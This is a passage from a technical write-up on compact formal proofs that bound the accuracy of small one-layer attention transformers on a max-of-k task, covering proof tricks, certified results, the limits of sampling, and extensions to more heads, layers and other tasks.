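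There are m − g + 1 tokens at least g below m, but the algorithm as printed counts only m − g. A comment after Theorem 15 also describes the allowed tokens as less than m − g, which would exclude the token m − g itself. The printed count is sound because it never exceeds the number of sequences that the check covers, but it is lower than necessary. In the example with c = 3, the printed count is 47³ sequences, or 83% of the group instead of 88%. With c = 19, it covers 31% instead of 46%.

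This undercount adds up over all the groups. A gap of 1, the smallest the algorithm permits, should leave nothing out. Yet if every gap were 1 and every check passed, the printed formula would certify a share of only (63/64)^(k − 1), which is 95.4% for k = 4 and 74.1% for k = 20. If the actual program counts the same way, correcting the formula would raise the published bounds with almost no extra computation.

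The gap also applies to the query token. With m = 50 and g = 3, the program skips every group in which q is 48 or 49, so the sequence 3, 50, 7, 49 counts as an error even though 3 and 7 are far below 50. About 3% of the length-four sequences whose largest token is 50 have one of these two query tokens.

If every group had the same gap, the included sequences would make up almost exactly ((N − g + 1)/N)^k of all inputs. For k = 4, a gap of 2 would leave out 6.1% of inputs and a gap of 3 would leave out 11.9%. For k = 20, the same gaps would leave out 27% and 47%.

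In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the gaps were typically between 1 and 5, and relying on them left out about 6.9% of sequences, close to the loss from a uniform gap of 2. A version of the proof with approximate attention scores certified 78.4% for the same network. The gaps therefore explain only about a third of the shortfall, and most of the rest must come from loose checks or the way the program counts.

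A single gap works well when the third tokens that fail in the cubic proof are the ones just below m. If they are exactly the tokens less than g below m, both proofs can certify the same share of a group. But suppose m = 50 and the only failing third token is 5. The cubic proof excludes only that token, while the sub-cubic proof would need a gap of 46 to avoid it, leaving only tokens 0 to 4.

Gross and colleagues sketch a way to recover some of the sequences with close tokens, but have not implemented it. The program would store the worst contribution of each token for each m, with separate worst cases for tokens inside and outside the gap. It would then sort the query tokens by how closely they follow the common attention pattern and determine how many of them each m can tolerate. Each table would have on the order of N² entries.

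A proof about log-loss would also have to account for the excluded sequences. Their log-loss has no fixed upper limit, so the program would have to calculate a separate bound for it.

### The mean-plus-difference trick

The check described so far counts the full range of the direct term against the margin. If the entries ran from −2.5 to 2.5, in line with their average size, the range would be 5, which is more than the estimated margin of 3.4 at distance 3. But most of this range comes from a bias towards larger numbers that hardly depends on the query token. Larger numbers are more often the right answer, so this bias often favors m over the wrong answers. The plain check can't account for this because it always assigns the highest entry to the wrong answer and the lowest to m.

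The difficulty arises whenever a program must find the largest value of a sum f(q, y) + h(y, m). Trying every combination of q, y and m takes N³ steps. The program can find the largest f and the largest h separately in about N² steps, but they may belong to different wrong answers y.

Suppose there are two query tokens, 5 and 20, and two wrong answers, 10 and 30. Keep m fixed, and let f be the direct term and h the contribution from copying m:

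| Term | Wrong answer 10 | Wrong answer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| f for query token 5 | −3.6 | 4.2 |
| f for query token 20 | −4.4 | 3.8 |
| Average of f | −4 | 4 |
| h | −2 | −9 |

The largest possible sum is 4.2 − 9 = −4.8, so the network is right in every case. Choosing the worst values separately combines 4.2 from wrong answer 30 with −2 from wrong answer 10, which gives 2.2, so the check fails.

Gross and colleagues avoid this by splitting f into its average over the query tokens and the difference from that average. The averages don't depend on q, so the program can add them to h separately for each wrong answer. This gives −4 − 2 = −6 and 4 − 9 = −5, and −5 is the worse. The largest difference from an average is 0.4, for query token 5 and wrong answer 10. Adding it gives −4.6, which is only 0.2 above the true maximum, and the check passes.

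This is the mean-plus-difference trick, which Theorem 18 states as

max [f(q, y) + h(y, m)] ≤ max [f̄(y) + h(y, m)] + max [f(q, y) − f̄(y)]

where f̄(y) is the average of f(q, y) over all q. The inequality holds because the largest value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the largest values of its parts. The program needs only about N² steps for each maximum on the right.

The bound exceeds the true maximum by at most the largest difference between f and its average over query tokens. For the y and m that maximize the first term on the right, some query token gives an f at or above that average, so the true maximum is at least as large as the first term. The bound is therefore nearly exact when f hardly varies with q, however much it varies with y. If f varies strongly with q, the bound is still valid but may be looser than the one obtained by choosing the two maxima separately. Theorem 19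 extends the inequality to any other summary of f that depends only on y.

The split of each position vector into an average and a deviation uses the same idea. In the sub-cubic proof, the program also splits the direct term and the total weight on m this way, since both vary little between query tokens. It combines the averages with the copying of m for each wrong answer, then adds the deviations for each query token.

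With k = 4, this refinement raises the mean accuracy that the sub-cubic proof certifies over the 151 networks from 34.9% to 70.2%. The benefit is smaller for longer sequences. With k = 20, the mean rises from 48.6% to 56.1%.

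## What the proofs certified on trained models

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 versions of the sub-cubic proof. They ran them on the 151 networks trained for k = 4, then on further networks for k = 5, 10 and 20. All of these networks have a vocabulary of N = 64, except a second k = 10 set, which has N = 128. Each accuracy in the table is a mean over 151 networks.

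| Setting | True accuracy | Cubic proof | Best sub-cubic proof | Sub-cubic without mean-plus-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4, N = 64 | 0.9992 | 0.9531 | 0.702 | 0.349 |
| k = 5, N = 64 | 0.9990 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.405 |
| k = 10, N = 64 | 0.9988 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.539 |
| k = 20, N = 64 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 0.486 |
| k = 10, N = 128 | 0.9972 | 0.882 | 0.622 | 0.390 |

The true accuracy for k = 4 comes from running the model on every input. The other true accuracies are estimates from importance sampling, which draws some kinds of sequence more often than others and then corrects for the imbalance.

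The estimated numbers of arithmetic operations, rounded to powers of two, are as follows.

| Setting | Brute force | Cubic proof | Best sub-cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4, N = 64 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 2^21 |
| k = 5, N = 64 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 2^22 |
| k = 10, N = 64 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 2^23 |
| k = 20, N = 64 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 2^24 |
| k = 10, N = 128 | 2^96 | 2^31 | 2^24 |

For k = 4, the cubic proof leaves 4.69% of inputs uncertified, or about 787,000 sequences. The average network gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, so it answers more than 98% of the uncertified ones correctly. The sub-cubic proof takes a sixteenth as much computation but leaves about 5 million sequences uncertified.

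Even for k = 20, the cubic proof ran in under two minutes. The bounds vary more between networks as sequences get longer. Their standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points for k = 5 and 4 points for k = 20.

The brute-force estimates look too high. Multiplying one position's vector by the head's four matrices and then by W_U takes 12,288 additions and multiplications. With the attention step included, a sequence of four tokens needs about 51,000 operations, and all the sequences together need about 2^40. The first estimate that Gross and colleagues published was also 2^40. The later figure of 2^47 implies more than 8 million operations per sequence, for a network with 8,320 weights. For k = 20, the same direct count gives about 2^138 instead of 2^148, which is equally infeasible.

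The cubic proof takes far less work than brute force on either estimate. It uses 2^25 operations for k = 4. With the same number of operations, brute force could run about 650 sequences by the direct count, or four by the published one, and would certify less than 0.01% accuracy.

Gross and colleagues also estimated how much of a network each proof leaves unexplained. They counted the numbers that a proof takes from the network without explaining their values. Brute force needs every logit for every input, which is 64^4 × 64 = 2^30 numbers for k = 4 and 2^126 for k = 20. The cubic proof needs about 2^14 in both cases, roughly the number of entries in its tables. The sub-cubic proofs need 2^12 or 2^13. Shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained, although their bounds were weaker.

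### The revised figures

In December 2024, Gross and colleagues lowered the bounds they had first published in June. For k = 4, the bound fell from 0.9845 to 0.9531 for the cubic proof and from 0.832 to 0.702 for the best sub-cubic proof.

The June figures were labeled "normalized", meaning divided by the network's true accuracy. Since that accuracy is 0.9992, dividing by it changes the cubic bound by less than 0.001, too little to explain the revision.

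The counting slip in the early pseudocode, which counted some sequences several times, explains the cubic figure much better. For k = 4 and a network that passes every check, the excess is 2 + 3m for each query token below m and 3 + 6m + 3m² for the query token equal to m. There are m query tokens below m, so the total is

Σ (6m² + 8m + 3) for m = 1 to 63 = 528,381

This is 3.15% of all sequences, so the early formula would give a perfect network an accuracy of 103.15%. The trained networks pass most of their checks, so their excess should be close to a perfect network's. The published cubic bound fell by 3.14 percentage points, which is too close to 3.15 to be a coincidence. The match also suggests that the program that produced the June figures had the same error as the printed pseudocode.

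The sub-cubic revision must have another cause. Even if that program contained the same error, correcting it could lower the bound by at most 3.15 points, but the best sub-cubic bound fell by 13. The bound computed without the mean-plus-difference trick fell from 0.758 to 0.349. Some of the checks, or the way the program counts a gap, must also have changed.

The 78.4% bound quoted earlier probably dates from before the revision. It came from a sub-cubic proof with approximate attention scores, for the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. It is well above the revised mean of 70.2% for proofs with exact scores, and close to the June mean of 80.6% for proofs with approximate scores. If the network's revised bound is nearer 70%, the sequences that the gaps exclude explain less than a quarter of the shortfall.

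### Approximating the tables

Many of the 100 sub-cubic variants use the same cases and reduce computation elsewhere. Multiplying out the network's tables takes on the order of N²d operations. A program can avoid some of these by approximating a table, computing its leading component exactly and bounding the rest.

The results depend heavily on how the program bounds the remainder. For k = 5, the best sub-cubic proof with exact tables certifies 70.5%.

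| Approximated table | Bound from the remainder's overall size | Bound from differences within rows |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | 33.5% | 68.2% |
| Direct term | 0.000005% | 64.9% |
| Both | 0.000005% | 62.8% |

With k = 5 there are about 1.07 billion sequences, so 0.000005% is about 50 of them, fewer than the 64 sequences that repeat a single token.

The better method, which Gross and colleagues call the max row-diff trick, starts from what a check needs to know. The size of an entry doesn't matter, only how far apart two entries in the same row can be. If the table is a product of two matrices A and B, then for any row i and any two columns x and y,

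(AB)_ix − (AB)_iy = Σ_l A_il (B_lx − B_ly) ≤ Σ_l |A_il| × (largest minus smallest entry in row l of B)

The right-hand side takes one pass through each matrix, and the program never multiplies them.

Suppose the row of A is (2, −1) and the rows of B are (5, 5.5, 5.2) and (3, 3.1, 3.4). The product is (7, 7.9, 7), so its entries differ by at most 0.9. The trick bounds this difference by 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4. A bound based only on the sizes of the entries would place each entry of the product between −14.4 and 14.4, allowing a difference of up to 28.8. This bound is looser because it counts any amount shared by a whole row of B, which cancels when the product's entries are subtracted from each other.

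A more drastic shortcut for the attention scores takes the leading component out of each learned matrix and bounds what remains, without multiplying the matrices together. For k = 5, this certifies 35.4%, about half as much as the exact table. The remainder of each matrix is small and looks like random noise. But the proof has to allow for the remainders reinforcing each other when multiplied, and Gross and colleagues found that the resulting limit on the error can be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Ruling this out would require either an argument for why the remainders don't reinforce each other or the multiplication that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

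The approximations save little computation at this size. For k = 5, every sub-cubic variant takes between about 2^21 and 2^22 operations. The savings would matter for a much larger vocabulary, where N²d is far bigger than Nd.

Networks whose attention scores are better described by a single component also tend to have higher bounds. For proofs of this type with k = 5, the bound was about 1.5 percentage points higher for each increase of 100 in the ratio of the leading component's size to the second's. The two are only loosely related, with this ratio accounting for 37% of the variation in the bound between networks for k = 5, and for between 22% and 42% in the other settings with longer sequences. Still, the proof is the same length for all these networks, so the differences in the bound come from how well the explanation fits each one.

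### Why the bounds loosen with length

True accuracy barely changes between k = 4 and k = 20, but the cubic bound falls by about 7 percentage points. The worst sequences get much worse as they get longer, while typical ones do not.

Suppose a sequence contains one m and k − 1 copies of the token just below it. If m gets ρ times as much attention as its neighbor, then

weight on m = ρ / (ρ + k − 1)

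The average ratio in the networks for k = 4 is ρ = 3.44. If a network for longer sequences had the same ratio, the weight on m would fall quickly. The last column gives the step in score from one token to the next needed to keep half the weight on m.

| Sequence length | Weight on m if ρ = 3.44 | Step needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 46% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 28% | 2.20 |
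| 20 | 15% | 2.94 |

For any fixed ratio, the weight on a single token goes to zero as the sequence grows, because every other position receives a positive share. But the step needed to keep the weight on that token grows only with the logarithm of the length, and tokens with much lower values take very little weight. With a step of 1.236, the scores of tokens 63 and 0 differ by about 78, so a single 63 would keep most of the weight against 10^33 copies of 0.

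In random sequences of twenty tokens, close neighbors of m are rare. If m = 60 and the other nineteen tokens are random numbers below it, the expected number of 59s is about a third, and the same is true of every other number below 60. With ρ = 3.44, the nineteen tokens together draw on average 13% as much attention as m does, which leaves m with a mean weight of at least 88%. In a pure sequence with nineteen 59s, m gets 15%. The network rarely receives anything like this pure sequence, in training or in use, but the cubic proof has to check it.

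By the earlier estimate, a check succeeds if the tokens other than m receive less than 16% to 24% of the attention, depending on the direct term. For the k = 4 networks, this threshold would leave about 5% to 8% of all sequences uncertified, reasonably close to the actual 4.7%.

If the same estimate held for k = 20, the proof would do far worse. With one m and eighteen copies of r, the copies would receive about 84% of the attention if r is one below m, 60% if it is two below and 31% if it is three below. All three tokens would fail their checks, and the effect of a failed check compounds with the number of third tokens, so only about 40% of a group with m = 60 would count. The actual mean over all groups was 88.4%.

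The networks trained on twenty tokens must therefore differ from the ones trained on four. Most likely they separate neighboring tokens more sharply, or the right answer leads by more when the head attends only to m. With unchanged margins, the token just below m would pass with eighteen copies only if the step in score were about 4 to 4.5, more than three times the average for k = 4. Training could plausibly produce larger steps, since m competes for attention with nineteen other tokens instead of three. The comparison between lengths therefore reflects both a harder worst case and a network that handles it better. A single network tested at several lengths would probably show a much steeper fall.

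The sub-cubic bounds, by contrast, hardly change between k = 4 and k = 10, then drop to 56.1% for k = 20. Much of this drop may come from the undercount in the printed algorithm, which limits the bound to (63/64)^(k − 1) even for a network that passes every check.

| Sequence length | Ceiling from the printed count | Best sub-cubic bound | Bound as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.4% | 70.2% | 74% |
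| 5 | 93.9% | 70.5% | 75% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 67.4% | 78% |
| 20 | 74.1% | 56.1% | 76% |

The last column is nearly constant. If the program that produced the figures counts as the printed algorithm does, the sub-cubic method itself loses almost nothing as length increases, and a corrected count would raise the bound for k = 20 much more than the bound for k = 4.

Without the mean-plus-difference trick, the bound rises from 34.9% for k = 4 to 53.9% for k = 10. This would make sense if the networks for longer sequences have wider margins, because the plain check counts the whole range of the direct term against the margin.

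A larger vocabulary also weakens the bounds. Going from N = 64 to N = 128 with k = 10 lowers the cubic bound from 91.4% to 88.2% and the best sub-cubic bound from 67.4% to 62.2%. The bounds fall even though random tokens are half as likely to land just below m when the vocabulary doubles. The networks probably separate neighboring tokens less well at N = 128, although true accuracy falls by less than 0.2 points. The cubic proof takes eight times as many operations at N = 128, consistent with its N³ running time.

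### Would sampling be enough?

Random testing is enough if the goal is only to estimate a network's accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the accuracy measured on n independent random inputs differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). About 73,000 inputs are therefore enough to measure accuracy to within one percentage point, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a larger error. This number doesn't depend on vocabulary size or sequence length.

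For k = 20, sampling would estimate a typical network's accuracy at about 99.5%, plus or minus about one percentage point, whereas the cubic proof certifies 88.4%. Sampling is clearly better for estimating average accuracy.

Whether the cubic proof takes less work than random sampling depends on the sample size. By the direct count of operations, 73,000 runs take about 2^32 operations for k = 4 and 2^34 for k = 20. The cubic proof takes 2^25 and 2^29, roughly a hundredth and a fortieth as many. But the sample can be much smaller if it only has to match the proof's weaker bound. For k = 4, correct answers on 288 random inputs are enough to claim an accuracy of at least 95.31% at the same risk of one in a million. For k = 20, correct answers on 113 inputs are enough to claim 88.4%, and testing them takes about a sixteenth of the operations of the cubic proof. All of these calculations are small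 for a modern computer, so the amount of work is a poor reason to prefer either method.

The cubic proof has no such risk of error, and it also shows which inputs it covers. For any sequence, a user can find m, q and c and look up whether every third token passed its check. If so, the network's answer on that sequence is right. A random sample, however large, can't guarantee that the network is right on an input outside the sample.

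This difference matters most for rare inputs. With k = 20, only about one random sequence in a million has no token above 31. A sample of 73,000 will most likely contain none of these, so a network could fail on all of them without affecting the result. The cubic proof checks these groups the same way as the others. For k = 4, the sample would contain about 12 of the 2,883 sequences in the group (31, 30, 2), and one or two from the group (10, 3, 2).

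A tester could instead draw a separate sample from each group. For k = 20 there are 39,565 groups, and 73,000 runs for each large one would total nearly 3 billion. Those runs would take about a million times as many operations as the cubic proof. Across so many groups, the risk that at least one estimate is off by more than a point could reach 4%. Each estimate would still be an average over its group and would not guarantee anything about individual members.

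The certified sequences stay certified if the inputs in use follow a different distribution, whereas a tester would have to draw a new sample or reweight the old one. A high average on a sample offers little protection against an adversary who looks for failures. A proof that leaves out 12% of inputs also gives the adversary many inputs to try, since it can't rule out mistakes on them.

Gross and colleagues present their proofs mainly as a way to measure how well someone understands a network, rather than as a more efficient way to measure accuracy. The measure combines a proof's length with the tightness of its bound. Sampling can't measure understanding, because it treats the network as a black box and works equally well with or without an explanation.

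### What remains unproved

Gross and colleagues derived the certified accuracies from theorems they argued on paper and programs they ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and neither part is a complete formal proof.

The theorems concern exact real numbers, whereas floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation. Let ε be a limit on the rounding error in the program's result b, and ε′ a limit on how much rounding changes the network's accuracy. The guarantee is then

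accuracy of the network as run ≥ b − ε − ε′

Gross and colleagues write out this inequality but do not calculate ε or ε′.

Small rounding errors in the logits could cause large errors in accuracy if many sequences had a logit difference extremely close to zero. A program could prevent this by requiring a safety margin. Suppose rounding changes the result of a check by at most η and the network's own logit differences by at most η′. If the program accepts a check only when its computed bound is below −(η + η′), the network as run gives the right answer on every sequence that the check covers. For 32-bit numbers and a network this small, both errors should be a small fraction of one unit, so the stricter test would probably reject very few additional cases. Someone would still have to prove the values of η and η′.

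A mistake in one of the general theorems would affect the results for every network. Louis Jaburi wrote the final text of the proof of Theorem 11, which guarantees that the cubic program never overstates accuracy. A careful written proof like this one can convince a reader that the algorithm is sound, but it does not show that the PyTorch code implements it correctly.

If the counting slip in the early version of the cubic bound was also in the code, as the figures suggest, it added about 3 percentage points to every network's certified accuracy, far more than rounding is likely to add. The results still looked plausible because they all stayed below 100%. A proof assistant would have rejected any proof that the early formula gives a lower bound, since that claim is false for a perfect network. Protecting the published numbers as well would require a machine-checked theorem about the code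 that computes them.

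## More heads, more layers and other tasks

The proofs so far cover one task and networks with one head, one layer and no perceptron. To see which of these restrictions matter, fix one wrong answer and multiply the logit difference by the denominator of the softmax. The denominator is positive, so the sign stays the same, and a check only needs the sign:

logit difference × Σ_i exp(a_t + b_i) = Σ_i exp(a_t + b_i) × (v_t + w_i + direct term)

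where t is the token at position i. On the right, each position adds a term that depends on its own token and no other. A program can therefore find the most dangerous sequence by choosing the worst token for each free position separately. Without the position values w_i, all the free positions have the same worst token, which is the earlier result about pure sequences.

This method still largely works after some changes to the network. For example, layer normalisation before the head could make the worst token differ between free positions, but the program could still choose it separately for each position. Changes that make the positions depend on each other cause more trouble.

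### A second head

With two heads, the logit difference contains two fractions, and multiplying by both denominators leaves terms that each depend on the tokens at two positions. The worst token at one position can then depend on the token at another.

Suppose the logit of the right answer, 31, starts 10 above that of some wrong answer. Head 1 adds 6 to the wrong answer's logit whenever the token 12 appears, and head 2 adds 6 to it whenever 20 appears. Softmax heads can do this almost exactly. If head 1 gives 12 a score 10 higher than any other token's, a single 12 among four positions gets 99.99% of that head's attention.

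| Sequence | Added by head 1 | Added by head 2 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 31, 12, 30 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| 20, 31, 20, 30 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| 12, 31, 20, 30 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The network answers both pure sequences correctly but gets the mixture wrong. Every third token in the group (31, 30, 2) passes its check, so the counting rule for one head would certify all 2,883 sequences, including six that contain both 12 and 20 and that the network gets wrong. The error grows with sequence length. With k = 20 and c = 18, about 19% of the group contains both tokens.

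A sound proof for two heads is still possible. The single-head theorem holds for each head separately, so neither head can contribute more than it does on its own worst pure sequence. The program can add the two worst cases, even if no single sequence produces both. In the example, they add up to a logit difference of 2, so the program can't certify the group as a whole. Without the token 12, the worst total is −4, so the program can certify the 2,700 sequences that don't contain it.

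With a finer count, the program could certify 2,877 sequences, all except the six real errors. For each pair of third tokens, it would work out how many sequences have the first of the pair as head 1's worst token and the second as head 2's. But it would have to consider up to N² pairs in each group instead of N single tokens.

### How many tokens h heads can pick out

With hard attention, a similar argument works for any number of heads. Suppose a network has h hard-attention heads. Assume also that their scores don't depend on position, that no two tokens have the same score, and that what a head copies depends only on the token. For a given query token, each head then selects the highest-scoring token in the sequence.

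For any sequence that the network gets wrong, we can keep the query token, every copy of m and the tokens that the heads select, and replace everything else with m. The new sequence contains only tokens from the old one, including each head's selection, so every head selects the same token as before. The right answer and the query token are also the same, so the network makes the same mistake.

The new sequence has at most h distinct tokens besides m and q. Therefore, if the network is right on all such sequences, it is right on every sequence. The order of the tokens and the number of copies don't affect these heads, so there are at most N^(h+2) cases to check, with N choices each for m, q and every head.

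With h heads, the proof needs at most N^(h+2) checks, which is N³ for one head, as in the cubic proof. This bound is polynomial in N for any fixed number of heads, but it grows exponentially with h. With N = 64, it is 2^24 for two heads, 2^60 for eight and 2^120 for eighteen, which equals the number of sequences of twenty tokens. For sequences of four tokens, two heads are enough to remove any saving over checking every sequence.

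Checking fewer distinct tokens would not be enough in general. For example, a network could have h heads that each add 6 to the score of the same wrong answer when their own special token appears. If the right answer starts with a lead of 6h − 2, the network fails only on sequences that contain all h special tokens.

Unless P = NP, even a program that avoids trying every combination can't be fast on all such networks. This follows from the vertex cover problem, which asks, for points joined by lines, whether a given number of the points can touch every line. Let each token below m stand for a point, and give each line its own head, which adds 1 to a wrong answer's logit if the sequence contains either of the line's two points. Let q = m, and let the right answer start with a lead equal to the number of lines minus one half.

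The network then fails exactly when the tokens in the k − 1 free positions touch every line. Vertex cover is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If a program could always decide, in time polynomial in N, k and h, whether such a network ever fails, then P would equal NP.

### How many heads a function needs

In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest heads that can compute a given function. Their networks have one attention layer and no perceptron. The input is a string of n bits followed by a fixed query token, and the network outputs yes if a linear score at the last position exceeds a threshold.

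Each head contributes a ratio of two linear functions of the bits, with a positive denominator. Multiplying the sum of these ratios by all h denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most h whose sign is the answer. With one head the polynomial is linear, so a single head can compute only threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a fixed number.

Viswanathan and colleagues found the exact number of heads needed to compute functions that depend only on how many bits are 1. It equals the number of times the answer changes as the number of ones rises from 0 to n. A majority vote changes once, so one head is enough. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd, changes at every step and needs n heads.

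The two-head counterexample fits this rule. The 31 and the query token are fixed, and each of the two free positions holds either 12 or 20. The network is right with no 12s, wrong with one and right with two. It switches between right and wrong twice as the number of 12s increases, which one head cannot do for a single wrong answer.

The degree of the polynomial does not always determine the number of heads. Viswanathan and colleagues constructed a function of ten bits that needs at least three heads, even though a polynomial of degree 2 has the right sign on every input. They also proved that 2^n − 1 heads are enough for any function of n bits.

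GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, derived the main theorems in about nine and a half hours from a single prompt, without searching the web. The researchers started a separate search that found the ten-bit function. The proof assistant Lean checked all the proofs, and people checked that the formal statements matched the paper's claims. The theorems of Gross and colleagues about pure sequences have not been checked this way. But the Lean results concern what a network with a given number of heads can compute, and do not bound the accuracy of any trained network.

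### A second layer

In a two-layer network, a token's attention score can depend on its neighbors. The standard example is an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and reads what followed it. Given the sequence 5, 9, 2, 7, 5, the head outputs 9 because 9 followed the earlier 5.

In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the position before it and copies that token. The second position then holds the token 9 and the information that a 5 came before it. In the second layer, the head at the last position attends to the position whose preceding token was 5 and copies the 9 from there.

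If the first token changes from 5 to 3, the 9 no longer receives this attention, even though the 9 and the query token are unchanged. The one-layer proofs use a table of token scores that depends only on the query token, but no such table exists for the second layer.

The replacement argument for hard attention also fails. In one layer, overwriting an unselected token with a copy of another token in the sequence never changes what a head selects. Here, replacing the 2 with a copy of the 5 creates a second match. The sequence becomes 5, 9, 5, 7, 5, where one earlier 5 is followed by 9 and the other by 7.

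A second layer also increases the number of label combinations. It can read from any position, so the first layer's attention matters at every position, not only the last. If the attention at each of k positions needs one of L labels, there can be L^k combinations for the first layer alone. With two labels per position and k = 20, that is already more than a million. A proof could track only a few positions and assume the worst about the others, but the first layer's bounds would then be loose, and the second layer would loosen them further.

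A first layer avoids most of this if its head always attends only to the previous position, whatever the tokens are. Each position's term in the second layer then depends on two neighboring tokens. The program can fix the last two tokens and a wrong answer, then work through the sequence from left to right, keeping the worst total so far for each possible latest token. That takes about N² steps per position, instead of N^k in all. A trained softmax head would only approximate this attention pattern, so the proof would also have to bound the attention to other positions.

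### A perceptron after the attention

With a single head, the output for a mixture of two different third tokens lies on the line segment between the outputs for the two pure sequences. A linear readout is largest at one end of that segment, but a perceptron is nonlinear, so its largest value may lie between the ends.

Let u be one number in the head's output. Suppose u is 1 for the pure sequence with 12s, −1 for the pure sequence with 20s and 0 for their mixture. Let the perceptron use two ReLUs to compute

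logit difference = 2 − 6 ReLU(u) − 6 ReLU(−u)

The result is −4 for both pure sequences and 2 for the mixture, just as with two heads.

Splitting on ReLUs can repair the argument when there are two third tokens. Each ReLU switches between active and inactive at most once along the line, so n ReLUs add at most n points to check. In the example, the extra point is u = 0. With more third tokens, the possible outputs fill a many-sided shape instead of a line, and the ReLUs can cut it into far more pieces. The corners of these pieces also may not correspond to any real sequence, so some checks may fail even if the network is right on every real sequence.

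Normalisation just before the final readout causes fewer problems. In its basic form, it subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by a positive number. The subtraction is linear, so the program can build it into the readout matrix, and the division leaves the sign of every logit difference unchanged. Normalisation between layers can change later scores, but it may be possible to remove it. Somani cites earlier work that did so in GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them. Somani also extends case splitting to sparsemax, a substitute for softmax that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero.

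In deeper networks, errors can grow from one layer to the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a proof that bounds the error after each layer by K times the previous error plus a new error, where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in every layer, an error in the first layer could grow about a thousandfold over the next ten.

That proof uses a crosscoder, which describes a network's activity at several layers with one shared list of features. For each neuron, the proof keeps the feature with the largest effect, the counterpart to the attended token, and treats the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the largest feature accounted for about 30% of the total on average. Training with an added penalty raised this to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. Training a network to concentrate its attention might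 similarly make attention splits tighter.

### Retrieving a different element

Gross and colleagues did not test their claim that the convexity theorems extend to other retrieval tasks. The sum at the start of this section shows when the claim is true for a network with one head. Each free position must be able to hold any token from some fixed set without changing the right answer. Positions that share a set then share a worst token, apart from the effect of the position values.

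| Task | What the label fixes | What the other positions can hold | Choices of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest token | Largest token, query token | Any smaller token | About N³ |
| First token | First token, query token | Any token | N³ |
| Second-largest token | Two largest tokens, query token | Any token below both | About N⁴ |
| Median token | Median token, query token | Any larger token in some positions, any smaller one in the rest | About N⁴ |

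Copying the first token is simpler than finding the largest, because the right answer is always in the same position. The program does not need c, since copies of the answer elsewhere count as ordinary free tokens. If n tokens pass for a given pair of first and query tokens, the program can certify n^(k − 2) sequences. In the worst case for the median, all the tokens above it are the same, and so are all the tokens below it, so the check involves two free tokens instead of one.

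The table shows only how many cases a sound proof would need, not whether a network with one head can learn each task.

The claim fails when only a token's neighbors identify it as the right one. Suppose a sequence alternates names and numbers, and the network must return the number after a given name. One layer cannot find that number from the number's own token and position, so the task needs something like an induction head. If a single token held both the name and the number, a head could match the name directly, and the argument for one head would apply again. The query token and the matching token would determine the right answer, and every other position could hold any token with a different name.

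### Parity and counting

In parity, changing any single bit changes the right answer. No position can be free, so a split of the kind used for retrieval would need a separate group for each of the 2^k sequences. Checking pure sequences doesn't help either, because if k is even, the strings of all zeros and all ones both have an even number of ones, and a network that always answered "even" would pass.

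If the attention is uniform, cases can be labelled by the number of 1 bits instead. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) defines uniform attention as the case in which W_Q and W_K are zero in every head. All the scores are then equal, so each head gives every position the same weight. If k bits come before a fixed query token, the head outputs an average that depends on how many bits are 1 but not on where they are. The position vectors add the same amount to this average for every sequence.

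The number of ones therefore determines the output, so there are only k + 1 cases. The case with j ones contains C(k, j) sequences. For k = 20, running the network 21 times covers all 1,048,576 sequences, 184,756 of which are in the case with ten ones. The result is exact because all sequences in a case produce the same output.

This label also remains valid when a perceptron follows the head, because the average is the only input to the perceptron at the last position that depends on the bits. The network would need a perceptron or some other addition to compute parity, since a single head with a linear readout can compute only a threshold function.

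Counting takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large and every token's count matters. For N = 64 and k = 20, there are more than 10^18 ways to choose the counts. Counting works best when the network combines the tokens into a few totals.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, built an automatic verifier for programs in C-RASP, a small language that captures some of what transformers can compute. A C-RASP rule can count how many earlier positions meet a condition and compare two such counts. For example, a program can recognize properly nested brackets by counting the opening and closing brackets and checking that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the two totals are equal at the end.

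Jiang and colleagues translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems. Each C-RASP count becomes a running total that increases by 1 whenever the condition holds. Kind2, an existing Lustre checker, can test whether two programs accept the same inputs, or whether a program accepts any input at all, without fixing the input length. Learning and verifying a program together took at most 300 seconds on each benchmark. No method can succeed on every C-RASP program, because the general problem is undecidable. C-RASP can't express parity, even though it can count the ones.

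A proof about a C-RASP program applies to a trained transformer only if someone also proves that the two agree. Counting is also a poor substitute for selective attention. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, when the query determines which item to retrieve, C-RASP programs and transformers with uniform attention must grow exponentially with the size of the task. Labels based on attended tokens therefore suit different networks than labels based on counts.

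### Compact proofs on other tasks

Two later projects produced compact proofs for other tasks, but neither split cases by attention pattern to reduce the work. The input in both is a pair of elements, so the number of inputs cannot grow with sequence length.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group. Its main example is the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, where combining two elements means applying one rearrangement after the other, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs and no attention.

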